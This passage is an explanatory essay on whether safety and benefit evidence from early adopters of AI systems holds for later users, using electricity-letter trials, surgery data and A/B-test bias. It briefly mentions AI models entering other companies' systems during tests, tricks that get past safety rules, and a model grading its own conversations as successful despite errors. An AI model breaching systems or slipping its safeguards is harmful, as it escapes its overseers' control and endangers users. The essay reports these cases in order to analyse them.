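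The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes a similar promise for AI. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. Google and Meta, whose models had both entered other companies' systems during tests, did not sign. The signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline, The Next Web reported. It is too early to know whether they will keep the promise, or whether the alerts will reach countries that didn't sign.

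## Whether evidence from early adopters holds for later ones

A warning about an AI system is useful in another country only if the system causes the same harm there. Good results among early adopters may also fail to carry over, because later adopters may differ from them in relevant ways. Some of the best evidence on how much these differences matter comes from letters about electricity use.

### Electricity savings that shrank

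The American company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households a two-page letter. The letter compared their use with that of about 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) brought together 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial compared households that got the letters with a random group that didn't, so its result was reliable for its own site.

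At the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. An earlier version of the study, Allcott (2012), used those sites to predict that a national programme would also save about 1.7%, worth $2.3 billion in its first year. But at the next 101 sites the average saving was only 1.26%. In a blog post about the study, the World Bank judged the difference large enough to affect whether the programme is worth its cost.

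Allcott used detailed records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to adjust the prediction for differences such as house size and heating. The adjusted predictions were still too high, by 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points depending on the method. Electric heating caused the larger error. Homes with it had saved more at the first ten sites, and it was three times as common at the later ones, so the adjustment raised predicted savings to about 1.9%, although actual savings had fallen.

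Some of the decline came from deliberate targeting, as suppliers often sent the first letters to homes that used a lot of electricity, which had the most to cut, and added other homes later. Other causes were unplanned. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and people there also responded more. For-profit suppliers tended to wait until the letters had worked elsewhere, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they took less notice of what their supplier sent them. The supplier characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline over time, so even someone who had known about all of them in advance would probably have expected too much from the later sites.

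Evidence from early adopters can be biased and still be the best available. Allcott found that a trial from somewhere else was a better guide to the letters' effect at a site than a comparison of that site's own electricity use before and after the letters.

### Surgery outside the trial hospitals

The letters became less useful as they spread, but they did nobody much harm. A surgical operation can become more dangerous.

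In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. After two large trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates. Wennberg and colleagues (1998) checked what happened elsewhere, using the records of all 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people.

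| Where patients had the operation | Deaths within 30 days per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| In the two trials | 1 and 6 |
| Medicare patients at the hospitals that ran the trials | 14 |
| Other hospitals that did many of these operations | 17 |
| Other hospitals that did an average number | 19 |
| Other hospitals that did few | 25 |

Even at the hospitals that ran the trials, Medicare patients died more than twice as often as trial patients. The trials had selected their patients as well as their surgeons, and Medicare patients are mostly over 65. The death rate was even higher at other hospitals. After adjusting for other differences, Wennberg and colleagues estimated that the risk of death at trial hospitals was 43% lower than at hospitals that did few of the operations. It was only 15% lower than at the busiest other hospitals, and that difference could have been close to zero. For some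 patients outside the trial hospitals, drugs might have been a better choice than surgery.

Later results sometimes match those of the trials. *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* found that deaths after this operation were broadly in line with those in trials, and suggested that growing experience and better drugs might have helped. The comparison was less favorable for stenting, in which a doctor props the artery open with a small tube. Of 307 stenting patients who already had symptoms, 10 died (3.3%), compared with 0.4 to 2.8% in the trials. Chance could explain much of that difference, since there were so few deaths. But *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* also found more strokes and deaths in everyday practice than many stenting trials had reported.

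### When a result carries over

A result from early adopters also holds for later ones if it meets two conditions. Early and later users who match on everything researchers have measured must respond alike, and every type of later user must appear among the early ones. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the formal versions of these conditions, which statisticians call exchangeability and positivity.

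When both conditions hold, early data are enough to calculate the later rate of harm, provided somebody knows how common each type of user will be:

later rate = sum, over all types of user, of (share of later use by that type × rate of harm for that type among early users)

Suppose an AI system causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 sessions when users check its output and in 6 of every 10,000 when they don't. Suppose also that early users check 80% of the time and later users 40%.

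| | Sessions with a check | Sessions without a check | Harms per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 |
| Later users | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 |

The rate of harm doubles even though the system hasn't changed and checking works as well as before. A company that quoted the early rate to later users would lead them to expect half the harm they will suffer. If it instead asked them how often they check, it could predict the rate of 4 before any of them had been harmed.

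That prediction fails if people who appear similar respond differently. An early user who is an accountant may check a tax answer against the official rules, while a later user may reread it and decide it sounds right. Both would say in a survey that they check. If later users who check have 3 harms per 10,000 sessions instead of 1, the overall rate for later users is 4.8. The British screening rule for premature babies failed abroad similarly, because babies of the same weight had a higher risk of blindness in some countries than in others.

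The prediction can also fail if some later users have no counterparts among the early ones. Suppose 10% of later sessions are in a language that no early user wrote in, and the other 90% have a rate of 4. If the rate in the new language is also 4, the overall rate stays at 4. If it is 40, the overall rate is 7.6. Even millions of early sessions could not show which is true, because none of them are in the new language.

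Differences between places can matter more than differences between people. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018) uses census data from many countries to study parents whose first two children were of the same sex. Such parents are more likely to have a third child, but how much more likely varies by country and year. The paper uses over 100 of these comparisons to test which information best predicts the effect in a new place. Facts about the country, such as how many people had jobs, helped more than facts about the individual mothers. The data included only a few facts about each mother, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, the result gives AI companies reason to be cautious about applying evidence from early adopters to later ones, because they may know a user's language and favourite tasks but not local conditions, such as whether there is a pharmacist nearby.

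### Do experienced users get better results?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, partly because these users brought different tasks. Within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the difference was about 3 points, or about 4 points once Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

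The comparison can't show whether early users learned to use Claude better or were better at it from the start. Newcomers should soon catch up if the difference comes from learning, but later users may never reach the same success rate if early users were better to begin with.

A comparison of current users also can't include people who signed up early and then left. Suppose 100 people join, and Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the other half, so the average is 70%. Over six months, half of the less successful group leaves. The 75 who remain average just over 73%, about 3 points better than a new group with the original mix, although nobody has learned anything. The healthy worker effect in factories arises in a similar way.

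The measure of success is also weak because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If Claude misstates a tax rule and the user thanks it, the conversation may well count as a success. The measure does seem to capture something real, since Anthropic reported in January that success fell as tasks got longer, which matches other tests of AI models. But it doesn't show how often a wrong answer led to a loss, which someone worried about harm needs to know.

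Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude and much less likely to hand over a whole task. Going back and forth gives a user more chances to notice a mistake, though it isn't the same as checking. To that extent the data fit the example in which early users check more. The newest users asked about personal matters more often (44% of their conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year before). An unchecked mistake about a sports score does little harm, so less checking by newcomers may do less damage than it would at work.

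Anthropic could separate learning from selection by following everyone who joins in a given month, including those who leave, and checking whether the same people improve on similar tasks. It would also need to account for new models, since a user who gets better answers in June than in January may just be using a better version of Claude.

Anthropic also found that in places where few people use Claude, early adopters still dominate and often use it for demanding technical work. This makes it harder to learn about later users in poorer countries. A company could study conversations from such a country, find few problems, and believe that it had local evidence. But that evidence would mostly concern programmers and similar users, so the company would learn little about the shopkeepers who might start using the system two years later.

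### Why short tests mostly reach heavy users

Companies often test a change to a product with an A/B test, in which they give the change to a random half of the users who turn up and compare them with the other half. Daily users are almost certain to turn up during the test, while monthly users may not. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call the resulting error *heavy-user bias* in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*.

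In one example, a website has 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so two thirds of its participants would be heavy users. A longer test would include more of the light users, about 87 after three days and nearly all of them after a week.

Real products also have people who visit very rarely. If someone has a chance p of visiting on any day, the chance of appearing in a test that lasts k days is

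1 − (1 − p)^k

Someone who visits about once a month has a 3% chance of appearing in a one-day test, 21% in a one-week test and 38% in a two-week test. When a product has many such users, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

*Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day test on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media service. The test included 333,870 people and tried a new method of ranking search results that favoured material like what a user had looked at in the previous week. For the first four days, people with the new ranking clicked on significantly more results. From the fifth day on, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The first people to appear were probably the most active, which gave the new ranking more recent activity to work with. A manager who had stopped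 the test on the fourth day would have launched a feature that did little for the average user.

WeChat now uses a system that estimates how likely each type of user is to have joined a test so far. The system warns staff not to stop the test while some types have had little chance to appear, then corrects the result for those still under-represented. Across 600 experiments, it increased the share of useful changes WeChat correctly identified by 28 to 37%, and reduced the share of useless changes WeChat wrongly approved by 17 to 29%.

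Suppose a chatbot company spends a week testing a model that gives medical advice a little more readily. Most of its evidence will come from people who use the chatbot daily and have some idea of its weaknesses. Someone who opens it twice a year, when a child has a fever, will probably not be in the test. Heavy users are the right people to watch for harms that build up with use, such as emotional dependence, but a week is far too short.

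### Faults in the model and faults in how people use it

Evidence about a fault in the model itself should hold for later adopters. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in answer to a particular question, it will probably do so for anyone who asks in the same words, wherever they live. A tester can check this in a minute. The fault is real even if only one person has found it.

Evidence about how early adopters use the model probably applies poorly to later ones. For example, whether a wrong dose harms a patient depends on whether a nurse reads it first, which varies between clinics. In the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, strong and weak businesses got similar advice but only the weak ones did worse, so the trial's average result would be a poor forecast for a town where most businesses are struggling.

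Many findings depend on both how a model behaves and how people use it. For example, the number of invented court cases that reach a judge depends on how often the model invents them and how many lawyers check that the cases exist. A later group of lawyers who use the same model for the same kind of research should expect a similar rate of inventions, but the number that reach a judge could be very different.

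| Finding among early adopters | How well it should carry over | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question | Very well | A new version of the model |
| A trick gets past the model's safety rules | Very well | A new version or a new filter |
| The model gets 5% of test questions wrong | Fairly well | Other languages, or different kinds of question |
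| One wrong answer in 20 reaches a customer | Badly | How carefully people check |
| The average firm gains from using the model | Badly | Skills, data and judgement in each firm |
| Nobody has reported any harm | Badly | New types of user, or better reporting |

Later adopters can trust early reports of a specific fault more than early assurances that a system is safe. If someone in London gets a dangerous answer from a model, people in Lagos who use the same model have good reason to be cautious. But a lack of such reports from London may only mean that nobody there asked the questions people in Lagos will ask.

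Repairs follow the same rule. A corrected model helps later adopters too, but training customers to check helps only those customers.

### Choosing where to test

Researchers usually work with whoever agrees to take part. In the 1980s, evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 local training centres, and 16 agreed to run a trial. Allcott found that American hospitals that host trials are larger, have more advanced equipment and tend to be in richer, more urban areas. AI companies have the same problem, because a clinic that agrees to test a medical chatbot probably has working computers and a manager with time for meetings.

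Choosing sites at random avoids this. Savings from Opower's letters varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have differed from the average of the others by about 0.15 points. The average of the first ten sites differed by about 0.4 points. When Allcott added sites in the order they started, the average did not come close to the accuracy of random choice until it included all but 10 to 30 of the 111 sites.

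When there is only enough money for one or two sites, choosing them at random is risky because they may be unusual. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) developed a method for choosing the few sites that reveal the most about the others. Their example was a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. An experiment in Bangladesh had gone well, and they had to choose where to test the programme next from hundreds of routes between home districts and the places where migrants work.

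The best test sites in the model were similar to many others, and it was unclear in advance whether the programme would work there. Testing at one randomly chosen site was almost useless. Testing where the programme looked most promising, and then assuming it would work equally well elsewhere, could be worse than running no new test. These conclusions come from simulations, and choosing sites this way requires earlier data and a fairly accurate model of why people respond as they do. Random choice requires neither, so it is probably safer when there is money to test more sites and little idea of what makes them different.

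A company may also know which difference between early and later adopters worries it. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) presents a method for choosing study sites that protects against a difference the researcher names beforehand. In one simulation, based on data from a Tennessee school experiment, the schools in the study are assumed to be better off than those that would later adopt the policy. The method then chooses sites that limit the worst error such a difference could cause. For a medical chatbot, the difference might be the number of trained staff, so the company would make sure to include clinics with one nurse and not just add a fourth teaching hospital.

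Results from early sites may not hold at later ones, even when the early sites are varied. Opower's first ten sites were spread across the country and differed in several ways that seemed relevant, but their results still overstated the savings at later sites. Variety helps only if the early sites differ in the ways that affect the results.

### Adjusting early results

When it is too late to choose different sites, researchers can *reweight* the results they have, counting some early users more heavily so that the mixture resembles the later population. Phan, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Transportable Experiments Under S-Admissability*, give each type of person this weight:

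weight = share of that type in the later population / share of that type in the early one

In the example with checking, each checked session gets a weight of 40/80, or 0.5, and each unchecked session gets 60/20, or 3. The early average then rises from 2 to 4, which matches the actual rate for later users.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when the important type of user is rare among early adopters. If early users checked 80% of the time, a million early sessions would include 200,000 unchecked ones, and about 120 of those would cause harm. If they checked 98% of the time, there would be 20,000 unchecked sessions and about 12 harms. Each unchecked session would then need a weight of 30, and nearly all the forecast would depend on those 12 cases. A few more or fewer harms by chance would change the forecast a great deal.

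Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. Allcott's household records included house size and heating, but not most of what made the early sites unusual. An AI company that knows only its users' countries and subscription types would have a similar problem, because it couldn't tell which users check the answers. A short survey of how people use the output might improve a forecast more than data from another million conversations would.

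### Releasing in stages and measuring again

When a company releases a new model to a few users first, it learns about later adopters only if that first group includes people like them. If the company starts with volunteers or paying subscribers, it will repeat Opower's mistake. A random 1% of all users is better but may still include very few people from a small group. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 write in Yoruba. A random 1% would include only about 1,000 of the Yoruba writers. The company could include 20% of them, or 20,000 people, and then reweight the results to calculate an overall rate.

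This raises an ethical concern, because it tests an untried model on a larger share of a group that may have weaker safeguards. The company can reduce the risk by having Yoruba readers review the conversations during the trial and by stopping quickly if something goes wrong. The alternative is to give the model to all 100,000 at once with hardly any evidence about them.

A company also has to repeat its measurements each time the model changes. Degtiar and Rose note that a result carries over only if both groups receive the same treatment. A drug trial usually meets that requirement, since a tablet in 2026 can be identical to one in 2023. A person who first tries a chatbot in 2026 will get a different model from the one early adopters tried in 2023, even if the name is the same.

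A company can cheaply run the same test questions on each new version, in many languages. But it also needs to measure again how people use the model, because they may check its answers less as those answers improve. Suppose a new version halves the rate of harm in the earlier example, to 0.5 per 10,000 sessions with a check and 3 without. If the same users now check 40% of the time instead of 80%, their overall rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2 per 10,000 sessions, the same as before, even though the test questions would show half as many faults.
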